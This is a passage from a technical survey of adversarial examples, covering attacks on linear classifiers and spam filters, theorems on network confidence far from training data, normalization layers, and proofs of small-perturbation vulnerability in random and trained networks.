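Goodfellow and colleagues considered a different remedy, which is to train the model on adversarial examples. For logistic regression, this has an exact form. If s is the score and y is 1 or −1 according to the correct class, ordinary training makes the product ys large. Adversarial training does the same for

ys − ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|),

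where the subtracted term is the most that an attacker can take away.

An alternative to adversarial training is L1 weight decay, which adds a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights to the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues expected adversarial training to be less harsh, because its penalty is inside the loss function and can fade once the model classifies the examples confidently enough, whereas the L1 penalty remains however confident the model becomes. They reported no test of weight decay on the 3s and 7s. When they applied it to the first layer of a neural network, even a small coefficient left the training error stuck above 5%, and smaller ones gave no benefit.

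To run the missing test, Galloway and colleagues set the initial weights to the difference between the average 3 and the average 7, then trained the model with ordinary L2 weight decay. They also trained models from random initial weights. The table gives approximate error rates on the 3s and 7s, with FGSM at ε = 0.25.

| Linear model | Error on unchanged images | Error under FGSM |
|---|---|---|
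| Original logistic regression | 1.6% | 99% |
| Difference of the average digits, no training | 5.2% | 60% |
| The same, then trained with L2 decay | 4% | 59% |
| Random start, strong L2 decay | 4% | 64% |
| Random start, strong L1 decay | 4% | 43% |
| Adversarial training | 4% | 29% |

All six models are linear and were tested with the same attack on the same digits, so linearity alone cannot account for the 99% error. Much of that error came from how Goodfellow and colleagues trained their model. Still, every model in the table has an error rate many times higher under attack than on unchanged images. A much heavier L1 penalty brought the error under attack down to 25%, the lowest figure that Galloway and colleagues report.

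Goodfellow and colleagues had concluded that linear models lack the capacity to resist attack, but adversarial training did better than they expected. They had also suggested that the penalty might fade, but it did not. With ε at 0.25, the subtracted term is so large that most examples stay where the loss is almost linear. There, subtracting the term inside the loss has the same effect as adding a penalty outside it. The weights kept shrinking, the model became less confident, and a few weights changed a great deal late in training. Training always reached the same solution, regardless of the starting weights or whether Galloway and colleagues added weight decay.

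Galloway and colleagues found a different weakness in the adversarially trained model. When they set a small number of pixels to full brightness, choosing those where the model's weights were most extreme, it did no better than chance. A model with no defense held up well against this attack but failed under FGSM, and the model with L2 weight decay was reasonably robust to both. They therefore prefer weight decay, even though adversarial training has the better score in the table.

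### Spam filters

Changing a few features by a large amount is also the usual way to attack a spam filter. Many filters are linear classifiers that add up a weight for each word in a message. Dalvi and colleagues in 2004, and Lowd and Meek in 2005, studied how a spammer can exploit this by adding words typical of legitimate mail.

Suppose a spam filter blocks any message that scores above 0, and an advertisement scores 6. If each harmless word has a weight of −0.5, adding thirteen of them lowers the score to −0.5 and the message gets through. The person who opens it still recognizes it as spam, because the full advertisement is there. The filter only adds up word weights, so enough harmless words can outweigh the sales pitch even though they don't change what it says.

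These attacks show that the weakness of weighted sums matters in practice and is not limited to images. They are weaker evidence for the claim about tiny changes, because a word is either present or absent and a reader can see every added word.

Spreading the weight evenly over many features keeps any single feature from counting for much, but whether this helps depends on the attack. Suppose there are 100 features and two models whose weight vectors both have length 1. The first model puts a weight of 1 on one feature and 0 on the rest, while the second gives every feature a weight of 0.1. An attacker who can change one feature by 1 can move the first model's score by 1 and the second's by only 0.1. An attacker who can instead change every feature by 0.01 can move the first score by 0.01 and the second by 0.1. For weights of a given length, an even spread gives the best protection against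 the first attack and the worst against the second. Galloway and colleagues found the same conflict when adversarial training against many small changes left their model vulnerable to a few large ones.

### Small photographs

Digits are simple images, and the changes that fool linear classifiers on them are mostly easy to see. Karpathy (2015), in *Breaking Linear Classifiers on ImageNet*, used photographs instead. He shrank 1.2 million labeled photographs from the ImageNet collection to 64 by 64 pixels, or 12,288 features each, and trained a linear classifier to sort them into 1,000 classes. Its best accuracy was about 3.0%, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

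Karpathy added a small multiple of a class's weights to an image to steer the classifier toward that class. The classifier initially mislabeled one photograph as a kit fox. After he added a little of the goldfish weights, it labeled the photograph a goldfish with high confidence. Adding the "school bus" weights worked the same way.

Regularization also affected how easily the classifier could be fooled. With very little regularization, its accuracy was 2.8%, and it assigned 100% confidence to the wrong class for images virtually indistinguishable from the originals. Heavy regularization made the weights smooth and reduced accuracy to 1.6%, but Karpathy then had to change an image noticeably to get a different answer.

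He suggests that regularization helps by making the weights smaller, so the image has to change more to move a score by a given amount. This explains how regularization affects the classifier's confidence, but not how it would make the answer harder to change, because shrinking all the weights and constants in proportion leaves the boundaries where they are. Regularization can increase the change needed to cross a boundary only if it also alters the relative sizes of the weights, as it did in Tanay and Griffin's experiments.

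Karpathy also gives an example with only ten features, whose magnitudes range from 1 to 5. Changing each feature by 0.5 raises the probability of the wrong class from 5% to 88%. The change to the input is not small, since its length is almost a fifth of the input's.

### From linear models to deep networks

These classifiers are linear except for the step that turns scores into probabilities, which does not change which class scores highest. Linear behavior can therefore be enough to make decision boundaries easy to cross in classifiers trained in the ordinary way on real data. This does not show that deep networks fail for the same reason, and Tanay and Griffin point to two differences that suggest they may not.

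The change that fooled GoogLeNet differs in size and appearance from those that fool linear classifiers. Goodfellow and colleagues fooled GoogLeNet on a photograph by changing each pixel by a single gray level, while the linear classifiers for 3s and 7s withstood much larger changes. The change to the photograph was also fine-grained and meaningless to the eye, whereas the weights of a linear digit classifier form a broad pattern related to the digits. Tanay and Griffin conclude that a linear model's trouble with visible, digit-like changes does little to explain why a far more sophisticated model fails on invisible ones.

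However, their comparison changes both the images and the model. Karpathy's linear classifier misclassified photographs after nearly invisible changes, which makes for a closer comparison with deep networks, but it was right only 3% of the time. A classifier that inaccurate barely separates its classes, so there is little reason to expect its boundaries to lie far from the images. Deep networks are puzzling because they fail despite being accurate.

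Linear models can also have noise-like adversarial examples. Tanay and Griffin found them in support vector machines trained on the 3s and 7s with too little regularization, so they suggested that deep networks suffer from a nonlinear version of the same overfitting. If so, the cause would be poor regularization more than linearity, and stronger weight decay should help.

In their 2018 article, Tanay and Griffin raised the weight decay of LeNet, a small network that classifies digits, by a factor of 1,000. The test error fell from 1.6% to 1.2%, and the changes needed to make the network misclassify an image became larger and easier for a person to interpret. They had less success with deeper models and more complicated images. In their experience, weight decay seemed to help less as models became more nonlinear.

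## Theorems on networks far from the training data

In nearly all ReLU networks, as in linear models, confidence keeps growing as an input moves away from the data. A ReLU network has finitely many linear pieces, so an input that moves away in a straight line eventually enters a piece that it never leaves, and from there on the network is a linear model.

### Pieces that never end

For a ReLU in the first layer, z is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, so the inputs where z = 0 form a flat surface. The unit outputs 0 on one side of this surface and z on the other. The surfaces of all the units in the layer divide the input space into regions. Within each region, each unit outputs either 0 for every input or z for every input.

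Each second-layer unit takes a weighted sum of these outputs. Within one region, this is still a weighted sum of the inputs, so the unit also switches on or off along a flat surface, which cuts the region into smaller pieces. The same happens in every later layer. N units have at most 2^N combinations of on and off, so the number of pieces is finite. Inside a piece, each class's score is v·x + a, with v and a fixed.

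Hein and colleagues point out that this also covers convolutional layers, which apply the same weights at every position in an image, and residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. It also covers average and max pooling, which replace a small patch of values with their average or maximum.

Each unit confines a piece to one side of a flat surface, so a piece is convex, meaning the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. An input moving in a straight line therefore can't leave a piece and come back to it. Since there are finitely many pieces, the input changes piece only a finite number of times, and the last piece it enters must extend to infinity.

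Consider a network with one input and the score

2·max(0, x − 1) − max(0, x − 3).

Below x = 1 both units are off and the score is 0. Between 1 and 3 only the first unit is on, and the slope is 2. Above 3 both are on, the slope is 2 − 1 = 1, and the score is x + 1. Suppose all the training examples lie between 0 and 4. At x = 4 the score is 5 and the confidence is 99.3%. At x = 10 the score is 11 and the confidence is above 99.99%, even though no training example is near 10. Below 1, the score stays at 0 and the probability at 50% however far x falls.

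### Confidence along a ray

Hein and colleagues' theorem concerns what happens when we multiply an input x by a growing number α, which moves it along a ray from the origin. From some α onward the input stays in one piece, where the score of class k is α(vₖ·x) + aₖ. Let k be the class with the largest vₖ·x. The softmax function gives it the probability

1 / (1 + Σ e^(−α(vₖ − vⱼ)·x + aⱼ − aₖ)),

where the sum runs over the other classes j. As α grows, every term in the sum shrinks to zero, so the confidence tends to 1.

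Two classes can tie for the largest slope only if x is perpendicular to the difference between their weights. Such directions have measure zero, so the theorem holds for almost every ray. The same argument works for rays from any starting point, including a training example.

The theorem's one condition is that no two classes have identical slopes in any piece. The one-input network violates it below x = 1. If we treat that network as having a second class whose score is always 0, both classes have slope 0 there, so the gap between their scores doesn't grow. Hein and colleagues call the condition very weak and find it hard to imagine a normally trained network violating it, unless the network's output is constant.

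If the first layer has 100 units and the input has 784 features, there is nearly always some direction that eventually switches off every unit and makes the output constant. But if the weights are random, a random direction has one chance in 2^100 of doing this. Because such directions are so rare, and the theorem fails only in the pieces that break its condition, these exceptions hardly matter.

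A common remedy for overconfidence is to divide all the scores by a fixed number, called the temperature, before applying softmax. With a temperature of 10, the one-input network's confidence at x = 10 falls to 75%. But at x = 109 the score is 110, and dividing it by 10 gives 11, the original score at x = 10. A fixed temperature only moves the point where the confidence reaches a given level. Letting the network decline to answer when its confidence is low doesn't help, because its confidence is high far from the data.

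Hein and colleagues concluded that only a change of architecture could solve the problem. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) proved in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* that a small change is enough. They add an extra class that stands for "none of these" and give it a score that is a positively weighted sum of the squares of the last hidden layer's outputs. Squares eventually outgrow any linear score. In the one-input network, with both weights in the sum set to 0.01, the extra class scores 1.3 at x = 10 and 192 at x = 100, while the ordinary class scores 11 and 101. The guarantee applies only in the limit, and at x = 10 the network would still be almost certain of its answer.

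Hein and colleagues' theorem has the same limitation, since it doesn't specify how far out the confidence becomes high. This matters for images because two valid 784-pixel images are at most √784 = 28 apart, and the last linear piece along a ray may begin farther out than that. When Hein and colleagues scaled up random noise until networks were 99.9% confident, most of the results were no longer valid images.

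For RBF models they prove the opposite behavior, and there they do give a distance. Suppose that each class's score is a weighted sum of terms e^(−γd²), where d is the distance to a stored training point. For any two classes, add up the absolute differences between their weights, and let A be the largest such total. With K classes, every class's probability is within ε of 1/K as soon as the distance r to the nearest stored point satisfies

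r² ≥ (1/γ)·ln(A / ln(1 + Kε)).

With ten classes, γ = 1 and A = 100, all the probabilities are between 9% and 11% once the distance r exceeds about 2.6. Weights ten times as large would raise this threshold only to about 3.0.

### How soon a network becomes linear

A network has a finite number of linear pieces, so it eventually becomes linear, but the last bend could be far from the data. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) studies how quickly the bends disappear. Its theorem covers two-layer ReLU networks that predict a number and learn by gradient descent on the squared error, in the limit of infinitely many hidden units and infinitely small training steps. In this limit, an exact formula gives the trained network's prediction as a weighted sum of fixed measures of similarity between the new input and each training example.

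They prove that the slope along any ray approaches a constant, and that its distance from that constant shrinks at a rate of O(1/t), where t is the distance from the origin. Going twice as far out roughly halves the largest possible gap. The rate comes from how hidden units switch on or off along the ray. In direction v, a unit's weighted sum is t(w·v) + b, which changes sign at most once. A unit that switches beyond distance t must have |w·v| smaller than |b|/t, so its weights are almost at right angles to the ray. Among randomly chosen units, the share that switch this late falls in proportion to 1/t.

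Real networks have finite width, so Xu and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained networks with two or four layers, and 64 to 512 units per layer, to reproduce simple curved functions such as sums of squares and cosines. For each of more than 2,000 combinations of data and settings, they picked 5,000 random directions. In each direction, they fitted a straight line to 100 predictions, taken from the edge of the data out to ten times its range. R², the share of the variation that the line accounts for, was above 0.99 in more than 96% of the fits.

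They conclude that the networks become linear almost immediately outside the data. The test is a little too coarse to show this. A function that stays flat for the first tenth of the distance and then rises at a constant slope isn't a straight line, yet its R² is 0.997. So the results are consistent with a bend up to one data range past the edge. The results do make it unlikely that trained networks keep bending far beyond their data, which having finitely many pieces doesn't rule out.

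### When a straight line is the right answer

Linear extrapolation is inaccurate if the true relationship is curved. Xu and colleagues' networks failed to extrapolate squares, cosines and square roots beyond the training data. With suitable settings, they succeeded on the sum of the absolute values of the inputs, which bends at the origin but is linear along every ray from it.

Xu and colleagues prove that the same very wide two-layer networks can extrapolate correctly to any distance if the true function is linear and the training data cover all directions. The region that the data come from must be connected and must meet every ray from the origin, as a cube around the origin does. As the number of examples grows, the networks' predictions then converge to the true function everywhere.

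They also show that 2d examples are enough to recover a linear function of d inputs exactly, if the examples point in d perpendicular directions and their d opposites. A linear model with no constant term needs only d examples, because its slope is the same on both sides of the origin, while a ReLU network's slope can differ between the two sides. For instance, x and max(0, x) agree on every positive number, so positive examples alone can't determine which function is right.

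Xu and colleagues tested the condition by training ordinary networks on linear functions with some directions missing from the data. They held one input at 0.1 in every training example, or restricted some inputs to only positive or only negative values. The networks' errors outside the data were much larger than when the data covered all directions. Xu and colleagues give the example of photographs in which camels appear only in deserts. Some combinations of features are missing, so a network may extrapolate wrongly to a camel somewhere else.

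*Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) extends the point to functions with bends. A ReLU network that learns |x| from an interval around zero extrapolates with almost no error, because the function consists of two linear pieces and the data include parts of both. A sawtooth with fifty teeth also consists of linear pieces, but a network trained on only three teeth won't reproduce the other forty-seven.

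Constant slopes far from the training data are therefore a fault only when the true relationship curves there or the data don't determine the slopes. The same is true of confidence that grows with distance from the data. A rod half a meter longer than average is certainly long, and the model that ignores width correctly classifies it as long with near certainty. The model with a weight of 10 on width would be just as confident that a rod of average length and twice the usual width is long, but the training data don't support that prediction.

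### Networks with smooth units

Many newer networks use smooth units instead of ReLUs. A common one is the GELU, which outputs z·Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Its output is close to z for large positive z and close to 0 for large negative z, so a single GELU unit with one input grows in one direction and flattens out in the other. One might expect a network of GELUs to behave the same way.

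Rocha and colleagues show that a GELU network can grow without limit on both sides of its training data. They trained a network with one input and 64 GELU units to reproduce x² between −3 and 3. A unit's output grows to the right if its input weight is positive and to the left if it is negative, and the trained network had 34 units of the first kind and 30 of the second. Far from the data, the network's slope was 5.50 on the right and −5.93 on the left. At x = 200 it predicted about 1,100, while the true value is 40,000. Of 15 networks of different widths, 14 grew without limit on both sides. In the other one, every input weight had ended up positive, so no unit's output grew to the left.

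A GELU network resembles a ReLU network far from the data because the outputs of the two units never differ by more than 0.17 for the same input. For fixed weights, these differences change the final scores by at most a bounded amount, however far away the input is, while the scores themselves can grow without limit. If a ReLU network's margin for one class grows without limit along some ray, so does the margin of a GELU network with the same weights, and its confidence also tends to 1.

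Sigmoid and tanh units behave differently because their output levels off on both sides. The output of Rocha and colleagues' sigmoid network, trained on the same task, leveled off at about 20 on one side and 23 on the other. Such units cap a classifier's scores, which keeps its confidence below 1, but the cap may be too high to matter. With two classes, a score of 20 gives a confidence only about two billionths below 1.

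No activation function makes networks extrapolate correctly in general. Xu and colleagues found that tanh networks extrapolated well only when the true function was also built from tanh and the training data covered a wide enough range. Rocha and colleagues restrict their claim about unlimited growth to networks with unbounded outputs and no normalization layers, partly because networks with many inputs often drift toward a default prediction instead.

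### Normalization layers

A layer norm takes the outputs of one layer for a single input, subtracts their average and divides by their standard deviation. Multiplying all the outputs by ten does not change the result, so a very large input no longer produces very large values in the layers that follow.

In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved two results about infinitely wide networks trained until they converge. Both concern the average prediction over random starting weights. For ReLU networks without a layer norm, some training sets make this average grow without limit far from the data. With a single layer norm anywhere in the network, the average stays within a finite bound for every training set. This worst-case bound grows in proportion to the number of training examples, so it may be very loose.

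The guarantee depends on training as well as on the architecture. If everything passes through a layer norm, a network with fixed weights has a maximum output, whose size depends on those weights. Ziomek and colleagues show that weights that fit the training data equally well can make this maximum arbitrarily large. The theorem relies on gradient descent not reaching such weights.

Ziomek and colleagues also trained small networks on a sine wave, a straight line and a parabola. Outside the range of the training data, plain ReLU networks continued the trend at the edge, while networks with a layer norm soon leveled off, wherever the layer norm was placed. Leveling off is wrong for the straight line, and they stress that a bounded prediction may not be correct. But it can still be more accurate than an unbounded one. When they trained networks on small proteins to predict a structural property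 and tested them on larger proteins, R² was 0.50 with a layer norm and 0.31 without, although the networks did about equally well on small proteins.

A layer norm inside a network does not always bound the network's output, because residual connections can carry large values around it. Most transformers, the architecture behind current language models, have such connections. Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025) prove in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* that a transformer's prediction is bounded for all inputs if a normalization layer comes immediately before the output layer.

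In one study, transformers were trained to infer a polynomial from a few of its values, with coefficients between −1 and 1. When one was tested on straight lines with coefficients up to ten times as large, its average squared error rose from about 0.00001 to 27, while ordinary least squares remained exact. The transformer's predictions had leveled off at fixed limits. A transformer trained without the final normalization had no such limits, but its error still grew sharply, so the limits were not the only cause of the failure.

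Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) note in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* that nearly all widely used language models have a final normalization layer. This layer bounds the models' scores. Many image classifiers instead use batch normalization, which doesn't bound the scores, as Rashid and colleagues point out. After training, batch normalization rescales every input by the same fixed amounts, computed from the training data, so an input far from that data still produces large values.

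Bounded scores prevent a network's confidence from tending to 1, but the network can still be very overconfident. After a layer norm, a vector of 512 features has a length of about 22.6. If the weights of two classes differ by a vector of length 1, their scores can differ by up to 22.6, which is enough for a confidence within a billionth of 1.

Final normalization also does nothing by itself to keep decision boundaries away from the data. RMS norm, a common version, divides all the features of an input by their root mean square. If the output layer has no constants, this divides every class's score by the same positive number, so the highest-scoring class stays the same. For given weights, the normalization therefore changes the network's confidence but not its decision boundaries.

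## Theorems on small changes to a network's input

A network that is linear far from its training data can still be highly nonlinear near it, so proving that small input changes can cross a decision boundary requires separate theorems. A linear model's distance to the boundary is its score divided by the length of its gradient. This formula also works for a network if the gradient stays nearly the same over that distance, which researchers have proved for many networks with random weights. For trained networks, they have proved vulnerability to small input changes only in a few simple cases, mostly by working out how training affects the weights.

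### The three-part argument

Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, set out the argument in three parts. Take an input x with a positive score. Suppose that the score is at most a, that the gradient at x has length at least C, and that the gradient changes by at most C/3 anywhere within a distance of 2a/C from x. Within that distance the gradient is then always at least 2C/3 long. If we follow it downhill the whole way, the score falls by at least

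(2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3.

This exceeds *a*, so the score becomes negative and the classification flips. A single straight step against the starting gradient also flips the classification, because the slope in that direction stays at or above 2C/3.

In a linear model, the gradient is constant, so moving the input a distance of a/C is enough to reach the decision boundary. The network version doubles this distance because a network's gradient can change somewhat along the way. It also requires showing that the gradient does not change too much, which is the hard part of most of the proofs.

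The usual way of choosing random weights keeps the input to every unit at about the same size, whatever the number of features d. Suppose the features have a typical size of 1, so the input's length |x| is about √d. Then a, C and the length of the step do not depend on d, so the step's length is about |x|/√d times a constant that depends on the network. For a color image of 224 by 224 pixels, |x|/√d is about 0.26% of the image's length. If the typical brightness is half the maximum and every number in the image changes by the same amount, that amount is about a third of a gray level, times the same constant. Daniely and Mehalel point out that a much shorter change would not be enough, because it usually takes a change of about this length to flip the output of even a random linear model.

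### Theorems for random networks

Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, proved the first theorem of this kind. It covers ReLU networks with a fixed number of layers, each much narrower than the one before. For any given input x of dimension d, following the gradient for a distance of about |x|/√d almost always flips the classification. This result depends on the network and not on the data, whereas earlier theorems had shown that for some kinds of data, every classifier has adversarial examples. Daniely and Schacham argue that cases where a robust classifier exists are more interesting, because people classify images without this weakness.

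Their proof shows that so few units switch off over the relevant distance that the gradient stays large, though its direction may change. This is a weaker guarantee than near-linearity. An attacker who keeps recomputing the gradient will succeed, but one who takes a single straight step may not.

Bubeck and colleagues proved that a single step is enough in two-layer networks, and they call their theorems a theoretical confirmation of Goodfellow and colleagues' hypothesis. In their networks, the gradient hardly changes unless the input moves by a distance comparable to its own length. This is easiest to see in a ReLU network, where the gradient changes only when units switch on or off. The input to a hidden unit is typically about 1, and a step of length 1 in a random direction changes it by only about 1/√d, where d is the number of features. With 150,528 features, about one unit in 1,200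 switches. The network may behave in a very complicated way over distances as large as the input, but an attacker does not have to move the input that far.

For ReLUs, the theorem requires somewhat more hidden units than features, though not exponentially more. Bubeck and colleagues add that the same direction would then work for every input. This direction is the sum of all the hidden units' weights, with the sign reversed for units that lower the score.

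Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, extended the result to any fixed number of layers. They conclude that adversarial examples exist because the functions the networks compute are very close to linear. The constant in their bound grows exponentially with the number of layers, so the guarantee weakens with depth. If the number of layers grows as a power of the number of features, a random network can give almost the same output for every input, so there is no nearby decision boundary to cross.

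As stated, the theorem covers only impossibly large networks. For a network with ℓ hidden layers, the proof requires the input and every layer to have width at least (Cℓ log D)^(240ℓ), where D is the largest width and C is a constant. Even if ℓ and C are both 1, this number exceeds 10^250 for a 224 by 224 color image. The true requirement is probably far weaker, since Bubeck and colleagues found the same fragility in experiments on random networks with several layers. According to Daniely and Mehalel, Montanari and Wu (2022) removed every condition on width in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*.

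These theorems all cover fully connected networks, in which each unit receives every output of the previous layer, but image classifiers usually have convolutional layers. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (Daniely, 2025) proves that random convolutional ReLU networks of any fixed depth and any width also have adversarial examples. The proof uses an isoperimetric inequality rather than linearity. Such inequalities imply that in a high-dimensional space, if a set fills a fair share of the space, nearly every point is close to it. So if two classes each fill a fair share, almost every input is close to the other class, whatever the shape of the boundary between them. A boundary can therefore be close for reasons other than flatness. However, the proof gives a longer distance than |x|/√d and does not show how to find the change.

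Daniely and Mehalel revisited the slope argument for convolutional networks and reduced the distance to about |x|/√d. A single gradient step finds the change with probability at least 95%. In their analysis, the gradient becomes steadier as the number of positions in the image grows, so the network is closer to linear over the step when images are larger. Their theorem assumes a fixed number of layers that do not widen too quickly. It also assumes smooth units, which excludes ReLUs, although they expect similar ideas to work there.

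### From random weights to trained ones

These theorems describe networks with random weights, as they are before training. The classes have no meaning yet, so a flipped answer is not a mistake. Training could change any of the three parts of the argument.

In a ReLU network without bias terms, the score at an input x is exactly g·x, where g is the gradient at x. If the gradient stayed the same away from x, the distance to the decision boundary would be the score divided by the length of g, which equals |x| times the cosine of the angle between g and x. This distance is small because two unrelated directions in d dimensions are almost at right angles, with a cosine of about 1/√d. The boundary would be further away if training turned the gradient toward the input. A linear model likewise becomes harder to fool when its weights point more nearly in the same direction as the input.

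Daniely and Schacham ran a small test on trained networks with two to eight layers that classified handwritten digits as odd or even. They scaled every image to a length of 28, so that |x|/√d was 1. For most of 1,000 digits, gradient descent found an adversarial example a few units away, which is several times the scale for random networks but only about a tenth of the image's length. The test does not show whether the trained networks were nearly linear over that distance, and Bartlett and colleagues leave this question open.

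### Slopes that training never reaches

Melamed and colleagues proved that training leaves part of a random network unchanged. Their network has two layers and m hidden units. Unit i computes max(0, wᵢ·x), and the score is the sum of these outputs, each multiplied by 1/√m or −1/√m. The starting weights are random with variance 1/d, and training adjusts only the first layer. All the training examples lie exactly in a flat subspace, and ℓ is the number of independent directions at right angles to it.

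As in a linear model, the parts of the weights wᵢ that point off the data keep their random starting values, however many examples there are and however long training lasts. At an input in the subspace where k of the m units are active, the off-data part of the gradient has a length of at least

√(kℓ/(2md)),

with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16). For 784-pixel images confined to 32 dimensions, with half the units active, this is about 0.49. If that slope persists, a change of length 2 moves the score by about 1.

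Starting the weights at zero solves this problem in a linear model but is not practical in a network, because hidden units that start out identical and affect the score in the same way receive identical updates and so stay identical.

A large slope at one point does not prove that an adversarial example exists, because moving against the gradient could switch on inactive units that push the score back up. Melamed and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing another direction. To lower a positive score, they add up the off-data weights of the units that lower the score and subtract those of the units that raise it. If there are enough off-data directions, moving this way increases the input to every unit that lowers the score and to none that raises it, so any unit that switches on or off can only lower the score further. Apart from its sign, the direction is the same for every input in the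 subspace.

The change needed to flip a score s has a length of at most

8√2 · s · (m/k′) · √(d/ℓ),

where k′ is the number of active units that push against the current answer. If k′/m and ℓ/d stay fixed as d grows, this is a constant multiple of the score. Melamed and colleagues estimate that training all but stops once the lowest scores among the training examples reach about (log d)². An input's length grows as √d, which is much faster, so with enough features the change becomes a tiny fraction of the input.

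The guarantee is weak at realistic sizes. For the 784-pixel images, if k′ is a quarter of m, the bound is about 46 times the score, while an image with pixel values between 0 and 1, treated as a vector, has length at most 28. The theorem also requires ℓ to be at least 32(m − 1)log(m²d), which limits the network to three hidden units for these images. Melamed and colleagues consider this condition a limitation of their proof, and they observed the same effect in experiments with deeper networks.

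They propose two ways to shrink the leftover weights. The first is to start training with smaller weights. If the starting weights have standard deviation β, the off-data slope is at most β√(2kℓ/m), so dividing the starting weights by ten divides this bound by ten. The second is weight decay, which works as it does in a linear model. If each training step multiplies the leftover weights by 0.9999 and there are 784 features, about 37,000 steps bring the slope below 1/√d. An attacker who changes the input only in off-data directions then needs a change about as long as the image to shift the score by 1.

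Melamed and colleagues tested smaller starting weights on a three-layer network, using digits projected onto a 32-dimensional subspace. Across 200 images, the smaller weights increased the distance to the boundary for unrestricted attacks and for attacks at right angles to the subspace, but made almost no difference to attacks that stayed within it. Removing the leftover slopes therefore makes the boundary harder to reach only for attacks that leave the subspace.

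The argument assumes that the data lie exactly in a subspace. Real digits vary at least a little in many of the directions that the theorem treats as empty, so training does adjust the slopes there, though slowly. If the data lie on a curved surface, a direction that leads off the surface at one image can lie along it at another. Melamed and colleagues leave open when their result extends to such surfaces. The argument is also harder to apply to convolutional layers, because their weights act on small patches with perhaps a few dozen numbers each. The patches in a large collection of photographs vary in practically every direction, so training leaves few directions unadjusted.

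### Training that favors fragile networks

Attacks within the data's own directions need a different explanation. In *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) attributed them to how training chooses among networks that fit the data equally well. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, further training with the logistic loss makes the weights grow without limit, but their proportions settle down. Lyu and Li, and Ji and Telgarsky, had shown that when the training steps are infinitely small, these proportions approach those of a solution, or at least a candidate solution, to the problem of finding the smallest weights that give every example a score of at least 1 on the correct side.

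For a linear model this is good news, because small weights keep the boundary far away. For a network, they can bring it closer.

Vardi and colleagues give a simple example with d training examples, half in each class. Example j has the value √d in feature j and zero everywhere else. One network that fits these examples has a hidden unit for each of them. Unit j computes

max(0, 2xⱼ/√d − 1),

and the network adds the output to the score if example j is positive and subtracts it if example j is negative. Each example switches on only its own unit and gets a score of 1 or −1. No change shorter than √d/2 can switch on another unit or switch off the example's own.

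Now let unit j compute max(0, xⱼ/√d) instead. The examples keep the same scores and the weights are smaller, so this network is better by the standard that training favors. But at each example, all the other units are exactly at their thresholds. Take a positive example and raise each of the d/2 features that belong to negative examples by 4/√d. Each of the corresponding units now subtracts 4/d from the score. As in Goodfellow and colleagues' argument, these tiny effects add up, and the score falls by 2, from 1 to −1. With 10,000 features, this change has length about 2.8, while the example has length 100 and the first network withstands any change shorter than 50.

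The general theorem covers m training examples of length √d that are nearly at right angles to one another. Every two-layer ReLU network to which training can converge on these examples is fragile, whatever its width. If the classes are balanced, a change of length about √(d/m) flips the network's classification of every training example, even though a network exists that withstands changes of order √d. The change is the same for every example, apart from its sign. It depends only on the training data, so it works against every network that this training could produce. This fits the observation that adversarial examples made for one network often fool another.

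The theorem covers only small training sets, with roughly √d examples if they are random. Vardi and colleagues tested larger sets, with up to 1,000 features and d^1.5 examples. At least 92% of the examples had scores within 10% of the lowest, and a single change much shorter than √d flipped all of those. Networks with 100 hidden units were about as fragile as networks with 8,000. However, to get close to the limit the theorem describes, they trained the networks until the loss was below 10^-30, which is far beyond ordinary training.

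Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, proved a similar result for new inputs and allowed much larger training sets. Their data form k clusters, each belonging to one class, and the cluster centers have length √d and are nearly at right angles. With about k(ln d)² training examples, the trained network classifies almost every new input correctly, yet a change of length about √(d/k) flips its classification of almost every input. Because the network is so accurate on new inputs, harmful overfitting is not the cause of this weakness. Another two-layer ReLU network is just as accurate and withstands changes of up to √d/8. When the clusters are tight, copying the class of the nearest training example also withstands changes of that size, up to a constant factor.

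Frei and colleagues explain the result by comparing the trained network with a linear classifier whose weights combine all k centers. If an attacker pushes the input a little along each center, the effects on the linear classifier's output add up. The robust network has one unit per cluster, and only one of them is active near a typical input, so pushes along the other centers have no effect. A trained ReLU network could in principle behave like this, but Frei and colleagues prove that it stays sensitive to all k directions, like the linear classifier. Of the theorems about trained networks, this is the closest to Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation, but it proves only that the network shares the linear classifier's weakness, not that it is nearly linear around its inputs.

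The result about the smallest weights also holds for deeper ReLU networks. The proofs of fragility rely on explicit formulas for the weights of a two-layer network, so they are harder to extend.

### When training favors robust networks

Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, study similar clusters but scale the centers to length 1. They attribute the weakness to the hidden units of a ReLU network learning to point along the average of a whole class's centers. Suppose there are 100 clusters, 50 in each class, and an input at a positive center has a score of 1. An attacker can move the input 0.01 backward along each positive center and 0.01 forward along each negative one. Each of the 100 moves lowers the score by 0.01, so together they bring it to zero, with a total change only 0.1 long.

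Min and Vidal replaced the ReLU with a unit that responds much more weakly when the input and the unit's weights point in different directions. One version in effect cubes the match between them. By their account, each unit then comes to point at a single cluster center. After the same change to the input, the unit for the correct cluster outputs 0.99³, or about 0.97, while the 50 units for the other class output a millionth each. To flip the answer, an attacker must move the input about 0.71, halfway to another center, and no classifier could do much better on these data.

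They proved these distances for the two idealized networks, but only conjectured that training leads to such networks. Simulations and a partial analysis of early training supported the conjecture. They also trained networks to sort handwritten digits into odd and even. The new units made the networks harder to fool and slightly more accurate, but the units did not learn to recognize individual digits, so the theory does not fully account for the improvement.

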